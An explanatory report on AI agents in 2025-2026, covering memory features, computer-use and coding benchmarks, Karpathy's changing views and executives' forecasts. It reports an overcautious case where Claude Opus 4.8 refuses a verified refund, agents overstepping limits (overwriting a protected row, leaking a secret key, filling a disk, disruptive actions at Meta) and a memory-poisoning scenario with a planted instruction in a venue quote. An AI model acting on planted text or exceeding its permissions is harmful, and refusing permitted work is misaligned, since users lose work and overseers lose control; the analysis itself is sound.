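Anthropic gave developers the memory tool in September 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a feature that it also calls dreaming. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that searches past sessions for recurring mistakes and useful routines, then reorganizes the agents' stored notes. Developers can approve the changes first. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, reported that its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold in tests. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, the agents must have completed no more than about 17% of those tasks before.

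Both companies' products now use memory for work as well as chat. In June 2026 OpenAI added a feature to Codex that turns a single demonstration of a workflow into a reusable skill, though OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) recommends it for stable, repeatable routines. In September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that each have their own computer and keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), some users have been able to text their dot since late October, and it uses the same memory over text as in the app.

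### Stale, false and planted memories

An assistant may confidently act on an outdated memory, whereas it would have to ask again if it had no memory of the fact. Mishra and Mishra tested a system that combines retrieval with a store of facts, and its success rate fell by 25 percentage points when they mixed outdated records into the memory at a rate of 30%. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) therefore introduces a test in which an assistant must recall valid memories and avoid those that are no longer valid.

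Deleting a memory can take some effort too. OpenAI says users who want ChatGPT to forget something should remove it from saved memories, the memory summary, old chats, files and connected apps, because deleting one copy may leave others.

Memories can also be false from the start. The conference agent might ask a venue whether 14 May is free and then write "venue booked for 14 May". In the next session, the agent would have no reason to doubt the note unless it checked its email. Compaction makes such errors harder to find because it removes the exchange that would expose them.

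An agent may also store text written by strangers. If a venue's price quote contains an instruction aimed at AI agents and the agent copies it into its notes, the agent could mistake it for the organizer's own request in a later session. The planted instruction, which would otherwise have disappeared when the session ended, can then affect many sessions and other agents that share the notes. Developers can reduce the risk by recording the source and date of every memory, keeping outsiders' text separate from the user's instructions, and requiring approval before an agent spends money.

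Caution can also lower an agent's success rate. In a small test, Claude Opus 4.8 had the full record of earlier conversations and quoted the correct refund, but sometimes refused to pay it. Its stated reason was that the only evidence was its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claim. It succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 100% for the models in the main experiment. Mishra and Mishra thought the refusals were arguably correct. Many companies would want a new employee to check with a supervisor in the same situation.

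### Telling an agent something once

Karpathy's complaint that "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it" was already too strong for ChatGPT in October 2025, because for 18 months users had been able to ask it to save facts. By late 2026 an assistant will often recall a fact from an earlier conversation without being asked to save it. Recalling a correction is still different from gaining a skill, which may require continual learning.

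Telling an agent something once is still not always enough. If the organizer mentions a speaker's wheelchair on Monday and asks on Thursday what the speakers need, she will probably get the right answer. If she only says "book the venue", she should check the agent's notes first, because even the best agent on DolphinBench failed about three in ten tasks that depended on a fact the request didn't mention.

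## Using a computer as a person does

Even if an agent remembers that the conference needs a step-free venue for 110 people, it still has to book one, and many venues take bookings only through a web page. When Karpathy listed agents' deficits in October 2025, he said flatly that they "can't do computer use".

### Looking, clicking and looking again

A computer-using agent works in the usual loop, but receives the results of its actions as screenshots. The harness takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's context window. The model interprets the image and replies with an action, such as typing some text or clicking 1,412 pixels from the left edge and 388 from the top. The harness carries out the action, waits a few seconds for the screen to finish changing and takes another screenshot.

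A programming interface makes the same work much easier. To change the date of a booking, an agent would send one line of text with the booking number and the new date, and get back a confirmation or an error message. On the screen, it has to find the booking, open the calendar, move to the right month, click on the right day and save the change. The screenshot leaves out whatever is further down the page, and a click that misses often produces no error message. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes AppAgent, a 2024 design for smartphone agents that could pick the right button and still fail because it was slightly wrong about where the button was.

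A company could connect its agents to software through programming interfaces, but some office software has none, and somebody has to set up and approve each connection. A new employee only needs a login. An agent meant to replace that employee therefore has to be able to use the same screens, including the web pages Karpathy spent a week on when he put MenuGen online.

### From random clicking to language models

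According to AI寒武纪, Karpathy's web agent for OpenAI's Universe programme was part of World of Bits, a project he worked on with Tim Shi and Jim Fan. He told Patel that the work was "way too early".

An agent that clicked and typed at random would rarely earn a reward. If it had to book a flight to Paris by pressing letter keys at random, it would type the city's five letters in the right order about once in 12 million attempts (26^5). It would still have to choose a date and click the right buttons to earn the reward.

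A language model can already infer that a box marked "To" is for a city. Anthropic released a preview of a computer-using Claude in October 2024, according to gentic.news' *Claude Computer Use Preview*. OpenAI followed with its Computer-Using Agent in 2025.

### Two-minute tasks

*OSWorld* (April 2024), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, is the best-known test of this ability. It has 369 tasks that agents carry out with real applications on a real operating system. One task is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation, and another is to fill the background of an image with green. A program checks the final state of the machine, so agents can reach the right result by any route. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site, humans scored 72.36% and the best model at the time of release scored 12.24%.

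The human score is not a very demanding standard. The testers were college students, and the median task took them two minutes. Epoch AI suspects that they spent much of their time on the longer tasks learning unfamiliar programs.

By October 2025, when Karpathy spoke to Patel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached about 61%, according to AIgazine. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 4.6 came out in February 2026, so models passed the human figure about four months after the interview. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% using only the graphical interface (windows, menus and buttons), and Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2%.

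### Tasks that hardly need a mouse

Epoch's review of OSWorld found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands instead of clicking. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value of the cell above. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can write a few lines of code that change the file directly. Epoch also saw Claude Sonnet 4 install spreadsheet-editing software that its harness had not provided.

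A high score is therefore weaker evidence of skill at using a screen than it seems. But even if Sonnet 4.5 had solved every task in both groups, about 16 of its 61 points would still have come from other tasks.

Epoch also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. In one, the user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big, and the checking program accepts any reduction in size, even one that makes the sheet unreadable. Other instructions are ambiguous. The reviewers disagreed about whether "align the first textbox" meant moving the box or the text inside it, and guessing what the task's writer meant is a different skill from operating a computer.

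The test has also changed over time. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced that the lab had corrected many tasks in July 2025 and renamed the set OSWorld-Verified. The lab has since changed the instructions of about another 10% of the tasks. About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, which also change. Scores also depend on the harness. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, notes that Anthropic replaced an earlier score of 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview after revising its harness. The newer score, in a table published by R&D World (2026), is 85.4%.

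The rise from 12% to 86% is still meaningful despite these limits. But differences of a few points between models mean little, and the whole test covers jobs a person finishes in minutes.

### An afternoon's work

In June 2026 XLANG Lab published a much harder successor. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as before. In one of them, the agent has to claim travel expenses through an old company portal. It must read the company's rules, match receipts in an email inbox with charges on a bank's website and find the employee's details in an earlier claim. A new email may arrive while it works and change the task. If the evidence is contradictory, the agent should ask the user, who is simulated by another language model.

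Claude Opus 4.8 did best, but it completed only 20.6% of the tasks, although it scores about 83% on the original OSWorld. GPT-5.5 completed 13%. Two people worked through each task before XLANG Lab accepted it, so the tasks are possible. The models did much worse on longer tasks, as one would expect if errors compound. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

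Agents forgot requirements from the instructions, overlooked messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. These failures were a bigger problem than clumsy clicking. In the expenses task, an agent read the rules and compared the bank charges, but then submitted a claim with wrong fields or missing documents. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

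Some failures did come from the loop of taking a screenshot and then acting on it. On one booking page, an advertisement with a close button drifts across the screen. The agent clicks where the screenshot showed the button, but by then the button has moved. People close such advertisements without thinking. Partly for this reason, only 11% of the tasks that people can finish within half an hour were also easy for agents.

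Agents still avoided the graphical interface when they could. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between these and the graphical interface. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Shortcuts can be legitimate, since a skilled employee might also write a script, and *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent a command line as well as a mouse. But an agent that bypasses the visible program can miss rules that the program would have enforced.

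### Partial credit and finished tasks

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, the average share of checkpoints passed, and Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%. Opus 4.8 also has a score of 20.6%, but that counts only tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint, so it isn't comparable with Astra's 72.6%. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, and an agent that passed 20 of 27 equally important checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 74% without completing a single task.

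The tasks also differed. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI used the August version of the test and only the tasks that work without an internet connection. Claude Opus 5, the closest listed rival, scored 70.2% on the same subset, so Astra's lead was small.

OpenAI's announcement gives no full-completion score for Astra. It seems hard to infer one from the partial score, because two other systems with almost the same partial score completed different shares of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had a partial score of 72.9% and completed 36.1% of the tasks, according to Anthropic. Sai, an agent from the company Simular, had a partial score of 73.0% and completed about 28%, according to Steel.dev.

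Several newer systems do have full-completion scores. Some come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard run by a partner in the benchmark, as it stood in late November 2026:

| System | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 32.0% | 66.9% | Steel.dev, from Meta |
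| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic |

Snorkel lists Opus 5 twice at the same maximum effort, 13 points apart, without explaining the difference. Changes to the tasks may account for part of it. The partial score Anthropic reported for Opus 5 rose from 70.6% to 75.4% because XLANG Lab revised the tasks and Anthropic made further fixes to their setup and grading.

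So the best agents of late 2026 finish between 30% and 45% of these tasks. That is probably a real improvement on June, since even the lowest figure for Opus 5 is one and a half times Opus 4.8's score. Nobody can say exactly how large the improvement is.

### Speed, cost and side effects

Agents are no longer slower than people at computer tasks, but they are still less likely to finish them. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, while the human median was about 96 minutes on the full set.

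An attempt by Opus 4.8 cost about $72 on average, roughly what an employer would pay for 1.6 hours of work at $45 an hour. About one attempt in five succeeded, so each completed task cost around $350. A completed task cost around $200 with GPT-5.5 and about $56 with Sai, whose attempts cost $15.70 each. These figures leave out the time a person spends checking which attempts succeeded, which matters more when most failures look nearly finished.

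An agent that operates a computer can also do damage. In XLANG Lab's tests, one agent published a project with a secret access key still in its files. Another noticed that the computer had 398 megabytes free and then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. A third ran into an unexpected prompt, repeatedly shut down the office software and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

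Newer models appear to be more careful. On an internal OpenAI test of safety in computer use, Astra's failure rate was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to provoke bad behaviour, so these are not the rates a customer would see. The company was also comparing its own product with a rival's.

General products such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw now include computer use. OpenAI recommends Astra for filling out online forms, updating customer records and organizing calendars. Evidence from daily use is mostly anecdotal. In June 2026 Willison asked Claude Code, running Fable 5, why a page had an unwanted scrollbar, and left his desk. When he came back, he saw a window open in his browser and move to the relevant part of the page, though he had never told the agent to use a browser.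 The agent's skill was striking, but the episode also raises concerns about what else an unattended agent can reach.

### Karpathy's remark, then and a year later

Karpathy's claim that AI agents "can't do computer use" was already literally false in October 2025, when the best models completed about three-fifths of OSWorld's short tasks. But he was judging agents as potential hires, and by that standard he was right. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released four months later, completed only 8.3% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 at its highest effort level, which is too few for an intern to keep the job.

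By late 2026 the remark no longer describes the problem. Agents can operate ordinary software well enough to finish a third or more of jobs that take a skilled person an hour or two, and most of their failures would remain even if they didn't have to use a screen. AutomationBench, a test from the software company Zapier, gives agents programming interfaces to 47 simulated business applications, so they don't have to click anything. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 31.4% of its workflows and Astra 41.4%. These scores are only loosely comparable with those from OSWorld 2.0, because the tasks differ, but they suggest that agents now have more trouble keeping track of requirements and checking the result than using a mouse. An employer who used one of these agents would still need someone to check its work.

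## Coding agents on unusual code

By October 2025 customers were paying well for coding agents, but Karpathy had got almost no help from them on the program he had just finished. He thought the program was too different from the code in their training data. Five months later an agent was improving the same program while he did other things.

### What went wrong with nanochat

The program was nanochat, which contains every step of building a small version of ChatGPT. Willison (2025) described it in *nanochat* as about 8,000 lines of code, mostly Python, that can train a simple chatbot in four hours on eight rented graphics processors for about $100. Karpathy spent a little over a month on it. He wanted people to learn from the code, so it had to be short and clear as well as correct.

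Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for letting AI write a program from a description. But Gizmodo's *Even the inventor of vibe coding says vibe coding can't cut it* quotes him saying he tried Claude and Codex agents a few times on nanochat and found them "net unhelpful". He wrote almost all of nanochat by hand, with an autocomplete tool that suggests the rest of a line after the first few letters.

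Karpathy's main example, which he explained to Patel, was how his code keeps the eight processors in sync. Each processor holds a copy of the model, reads different text and calculates its own changes to the weights. The processors have to average these changes, or the copies would drift apart. With only two processors, if one calculated an increase of 0.2 for a weight and the other 0.4, both would have to raise it by 0.3. PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks, has a component called Distributed Data Parallel (DDP) that does this automatically. Karpathy didn't need it, so he left it out and put his own averaging routine in the step that updates the weights.

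The agents kept trying to make him use DDP, even though his replacement for it was in the code they were reading. Adding DDP would at best have done the same averaging twice. It was a sensible first guess, since leaving DDP out of an ordinary program could be a serious bug.

The agents also used outdated functions and added code to handle errors that Karpathy was content to leave unhandled. He could clean up their code, but then using them saved him no work. Patel was surprised because most of the techniques in nanochat had appeared in published papers. Karpathy answered that the models had learned the techniques but could not fit them into a program with its own style and assumptions.

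Models did help with two parts of the program. One was the code that generates a report, where the work was routine and mistakes did little harm. The other was the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Karpathy wanted a faster version in Rust, a language he was fairly new to. He felt safe letting a model write some of it because he had tests and a Python version that he fully understood.

The tokenizer fits two explanations of when agents succeed. The work was familiar, because there is a lot of Rust on the internet, and it was easy to check, because the tests could catch mistakes. In October, Karpathy emphasized familiarity.

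### Too much memory

Karpathy said the models had "too much memory from all the typical ways of doing things". A model can recite a random string after training on it only once or twice, which no person could do. He considers people's poor memory an advantage because it forces them to look for general patterns.

This was one of his reasons for wanting a "cognitive core" that looks up most facts. He thought today's models are so large partly because the internet is full of garbage, which they use most of their weights to memorize. Better models could help select cleaner training text, and a large model could then teach a small one. Patel wondered why the core would need even a billion weights, given how quickly models were shrinking. Karpathy replied that it should keep some basic knowledge, since a model that had to look up everything could not think in its head.

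A cognitive core probably would not have solved the problem with nanochat. A model that had never heard of DDP would not have recommended it from memory, but it would have found DDP if it looked up how PyTorch programs normally coordinate eight processors. The agents trusted the convention over the code in front of them, and a model can make the same mistake with a convention it has just read about.

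The diagnosis is also hard to test, because almost any failure can be blamed on unusual code unless somebody says beforehand which code counts as unusual. Karpathy had written that nanochat was possibly "too far off the data distribution", and one programmer on Hacker News joked that this must be why the models had always been useless to him.

### From 20% to 80%

In November 2025, Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and in December the proportions were reversed. He described the change in a January 2026 post, which The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* summarizes. He wrote that agents still made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, did not ask when they were confused, and rarely objected to a bad request. They might also write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, then shorten the code as soon as he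 asked.

On 26 February Karpathy went further, writing in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He added that there were "a number of asterisks". His example was a dashboard for analysing video, which an agent built in 30 minutes from a description in English and which would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* attributes his change of mind to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2.

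He had been just as blunt in October, when he said that agents "just don't work". The models had improved since then, but he was also on a break in December and had more time for side projects, many of which were probably better suited to agents than nanochat. Agents' training data contains many dashboards, for example.

Agents may have struggled with nanochat itself for longer. *Karpathy's Honest Take*, a small gu-log blog post dated 10 February 2026, says in its title that agents still could not optimize his code. It suggests giving them a contract that spells out which settings they may change.

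Karpathy gave a fuller account at an event held on 20 April, according to the investment firm Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). An AI model tidied the transcript he published in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), so the wording may not be exactly his. He said that agents' code could still be bloated and brittle, and compared agents to interns who need supervision. In his MenuGen app, an agent had matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address. Customers who used different addresses for the two would not get the credits they had paid for.

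He also described microGPT, his attempt to make the code for training a language model as simple as possible. He repeatedly asked a model to simplify it further, but it could not. He said the task felt outside what reinforcement learning had trained the model to do.

Karpathy's diagnosis had changed since October. He now thought that models do best on tasks that AI companies have chosen to train them on and whose results a program can check. He suspected there was no good reward for tasteful code, but saw no fundamental obstacle to adding one. This remedy would give the models more training, whereas in October he had proposed removing knowledge from them.

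All these statements date from before May 2026, when Karpathy joined Anthropic, so he was not yet praising his employer's product.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent experiments on a small training program derived from nanochat. The agent edits a code file, trains a small language model for five minutes and checks the score. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the agent keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise restores the old version. It can run about 12 experiments an hour on one processor.

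The score is the number of bits per byte the model needs to encode text it has not trained on, so a lower score means better prediction. Karpathy's part is to write a page of instructions for the agent.

Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Applied to a larger model, these changes cut the training time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is the time eight processors take to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. It had already fallen from 3.04 hours at the end of January, a figure Willison (2026) quotes from Karpathy.

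About 97% of the experiments did not produce one of the 20 improvements, but that hardly mattered, because testing a bad idea took five minutes of computer time and it was rejected on its score without anyone reading the code. In October, Karpathy had to read every suggestion himself, so an agent that was wrong 97% of the time would have been useless to him, even if the other 3% of its suggestions were excellent.

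The results count against the strongest version of Karpathy's October claim, that agents cannot work on code like his, because the agent understood the training code well enough to improve it. But that code was only 630 lines long, far shorter than the full program, and the agent had to improve a score rather than satisfy Karpathy.

Kahn also reports that critics said autoresearch merely rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods for automatically tuning machine-learning programs. Karpathy replied that one of these methods, neural architecture search, was "totally useless by comparison", because his system used a language model that could write any code and learn from earlier experiments.

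In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared agents with several older methods on Karpathy's task. They extracted 14 settings from his program, such as the number of layers and the size of each update to the weights. The older methods could change only these settings, within ranges the researchers chose. They gave each method 24 hours of training time and ran it three times.

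| Method | Best score in bits per byte (average of three runs) |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | about 0.991 |
| Settings chosen at random | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing the code, using Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 |
| Agent editing the code, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a statistical method from 2011 | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid of an older method and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The researchers conclude that agents fall short of the best older method. With Opus 4.6, however, the gap is 0.0002, much smaller than the variation between runs, so it is fairer to call the result a tie. Even a tie weakens Karpathy's reply, although the study did not include neural architecture search. Leaving out the time the language models took to respond also favours the agents.

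The hybrid did best. On most trials it used an older method called CMA-ES, which uses earlier results to estimate where good settings are likely to be. On 30% of trials, a language model received those estimates and could propose different settings. The language models could draw on general knowledge of how neural networks usually behave, but they were poor at keeping track of earlier results. Two of the methods based on the smaller Qwen model received every earlier result but still ran out of memory about as often as random search.

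Unlike TPE, the agent can add new parts to a program. For a second round, Karpathy told it to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public project for training a similar model quickly. He wrote on Hacker News that the agent then added new components to the model, some of which helped, and that the training time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. In October he had thought agents were bad at writing this kind of code, which was new and part of an unusual program. But the ideas came from modded-nanogpt, at his suggestion, and he had already taken many of nanochat's earlier improvements from the same project.

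### Work with an answer to match

A measurable score explains much of the difference between October and March. The models had also improved by March, but on microGPT, where the goal was simplicity, they still failed on Karpathy's kind of code. He could have scored the program's length, but an agent might then have written a very short program that nobody could read, defeating the purpose.

Other successes with large or old programs also had a way to check the agent's work. Willison describes how Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, a program for generating web pages that he created in 2005. The agent found dozens of small improvements that together made Liquid 53% faster. Speed was an obvious measure of progress, and a script ran tests after each change.

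Translating a program into another language is even easier to check, because the old version shows what the new one should do. Willison quotes a developer of the Ladybird web browser who used Claude Code and Codex to translate its JavaScript engine into Rust. The result was about 25,000 lines, and its output had to match the original's byte for byte. The work took two weeks instead of several months. The developer chose what to translate and in what order, and guided the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

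The July 2026 Rust port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, also had an existing program to match. These projects are much larger versions of what had worked in October 2025, when Karpathy rewrote his tokenizer with a model's help. They show that agents can now handle far more code, but they provide little evidence of how well agents handle code whose design is still undecided.

Having a score to improve is not the whole explanation, because most of the work Karpathy handed to agents in December had no single score. Models had also become better at ordinary programming.

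### Languages that hardly anyone uses

Researchers can separate familiarity from difficulty by setting the same problem in a common programming language and a very rare one. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems for *EsoLang-Bench*, such as adding two numbers or checking whether brackets match. The leading models solved all of them in Python. The researchers then asked for solutions in languages invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of numbers and change them, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. The researchers counted 684,596 projects labelled Python on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare.

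The models did very badly, even with the language's manual and several attempts. But they were not working as full agents. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, repeated the test with agents that could edit files and run their programs as often as they liked. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4:

| Language | Best result without a workspace | As an agent |
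|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

When working in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the code, and corrected the Python when something went wrong. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 characters, which passed. Python let the agent refer to each number by name instead of keeping track of where it was stored, as Brainfuck requires.

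When the researchers banned this trick, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. GPT-5.4 had solved only five without a workspace, so running and correcting its own code seems to account for roughly 24 more, and the generator for another 50.

This is good evidence that an agent can work in a language it has rarely seen. It is also some evidence against removing knowledge from models, because the best agents relied on knowing a common language very well. JavaScript and Rust worked almost as well as Python for GPT-5.4.

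Weaker agents fit Karpathy's October diagnosis much better. Six agents scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, but between 11% and nearly 100% on the rare languages. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% on the first and 11.3% on the second. A company that uses its own internal language could therefore badly misjudge an agent if it relied on an ordinary coding benchmark.

Explaining the generator trick in words hardly helped weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the explanation, but 64 when the researchers also gave it working Python helper code. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the code.

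### Code that looks familiar

An agent is unlikely to mistake Brainfuck for ordinary Python, but nanochat is Python, uses PyTorch and looks ordinary until the reader notices what Karpathy left out. Falling back on a familiar method was the mistake he complained about in nanochat, but it was a clever solution in Brainfuck because only the output counted.

The rare-language tests also have exact answers, so they can't show whether an agent respects a design choice that doesn't affect the output. METR's study of code review comes closer to testing this, since maintainers rejected some patches for ignoring a project's conventions, but the newest model in the study predates the improvement that Karpathy noticed in December.

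In a simple, direct test, researchers could replace a standard component in each of several private projects with a working one of their own, then ask agents to make an unrelated change. They would count how often the agents restored the standard component, with and without a note explaining the replacement. The result would matter to many employers, because company code is often written in a common language but follows local rules that are absent from models' training data.

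## What company leaders said about agents, 2025 to 2026

Karpathy publicly changed his mind about coding agents and explained why. Company leaders seldom do that, so the way to tell whether they changed their minds is to compare each leader's statements on the same question over time. Some gave a later date, and some narrowed their claims, for example from all office work to coding. Others replaced "worker" with a more modest term or chose a different measure of success.

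### Altman's agents

In his essay "Reflections", published on 6 January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that 2025 might bring the first agents to "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes this prediction in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* A handful of agents doing paid work would fulfil the first part of the prediction, but the second part requires agents to make a visible difference to what companies produce.

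Soon afterwards Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would do things like fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms. Later that month OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used web pages to do errands like these.

In June, Altman made a narrower claim about agents in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that 2025 had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", and his only example was writing code. He did not mention the output of companies again, although he wrote that some scientists reported being two or three times more productive. His other predictions were bolder. He expected systems that could find "novel insights" in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027. He also called AI's contribution to AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

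When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, Altman told reporters that it still lacked something important for AGI. He said, for example, that it did not keep learning after deployment, a gap Karpathy also listed ten weeks later. In late October Altman set goals of building an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Unlike the intern in Karpathy's definition of an agent, this one would work on OpenAI's own research, and OpenAI would judge whether it had met the goal. In September 2026 the company said that it had.

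In a late-2025 interview summarized by Bytepawn, Altman expected agents to take over most of the coordination that people now do by email and chat. OpenAI was not yet using such an agent itself, but he took seriously the idea that AI would run whole divisions of companies within a few years. In August 2026 he said on a podcast that he avoided using Codex for his own work. Asked what would make him use it more, he answered "I don't really know", according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). His habits differed from the way he had expected offices to work, though one executive's habits are weak evidence about a product, particularly one for programmers.

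Altman did not set a later date for agents to change the output of companies. He moved on to claims about coding and research.

### Amodei's dates

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In June 2026, nine months after that period ended, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was producing "most of the code at major AI companies". That is a smaller share of code, at a much smaller group of companies, than he had predicted. He offered it as an example of rapid progress and did not mention the earlier prediction.

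His main forecast changed less. In October 2025 Roytburg quoted him saying AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In January 2026 he wrote, according to Semafor, that powerful AI could be two years away. In June he thought powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". The far end of his range therefore moved from 2027 to mid-2028, a change small enough that the different wordings might explain it.

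### Hassabis, Nadella and Huang

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in March 2025 that human-level AI might emerge in five to ten years. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he repeated his estimate from a year earlier, a chance of about 50% by the end of the decade. He added that coding and mathematics would be easier to automate than natural science because their results are easier to check. These were forecasts of AGI, so they do not show what he expected of agents in any particular year. But the far end of his five-to-ten-year range was 2035, so predicting a decade in October 2025 was not eccentric.

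In February 2025, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Patel that the real benchmark for AI would be the world economy growing at 10% a year. When they spoke again that autumn, he was still more interested in economic growth than in AGI, according to Bytepawn. He thought AI might compress the 200 years of the Industrial Revolution into 20 or 25. In his view, the hard part was getting organizations to change how they work, which better models would not do for them.

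Jensen Huang did not specify a task or a success rate when he spoke of the "year of AI agents," so he never had to withdraw the claim. His company, Nvidia, sells chips both to firms whose agents work and to firms that are still trying to make them work.

The slogan reappeared a year later, in April 2026, when Sonya Huang, a partner at Sequoia, told the firm's conference that 2026 was the year of agents because models, tools and harnesses had finally come together. She had not made the original forecast. Her colleague Pat Grady advised founders to exploit the gap between what models could do and what the largest companies had put to use.

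### Meta's plan to replace work with agents

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and its rivals would probably have an AI that year that could do the work of a mid-level engineer. A year later, Meta's executives discussed reorganizing the company on that assumption at a retreat. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* describes a plan for small "pods" of people overseeing agents, fewer middle managers, and engineers and designers becoming general-purpose "builders". Some teams might have shrunk by 60%.

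The plan, Project OT, had two stages. Meta carried out the first on 20 May 2026, laying off about 10% of its staff, or roughly 8,000 people, and moving another 7,000 to AI work. The night before, Zuckerberg had stopped planning for the second, which was due in November. Capital's *Planul lui Mark Zuckerberg de a înlocui angajații Meta cu AI*, which follows a Reuters investigation, includes Meta's reply that the 60% applied only to certain teams in the most drastic scenarios and covered transfers as well as layoffs.

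Meta's internal figures help explain the disappointment. Code changes to its internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features rose by 36%, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. The gap suggests that many of the extra changes achieved little, although much infrastructure work never appears as a feature. Serious technical and security incidents rose by 40%, TechSpot reports. In April an internal post warned that poorly supervised agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

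*Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, by Paul and Rozen, reports that Zuckerberg told a staff meeting on 2 July that the development of agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the previous four months. He said that in January and February his senior staff had been "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code and had worried mainly that Meta would adapt too slowly. He still expected more significant benefits from Meta's AI investments within three to six months, or between October and the start of January.

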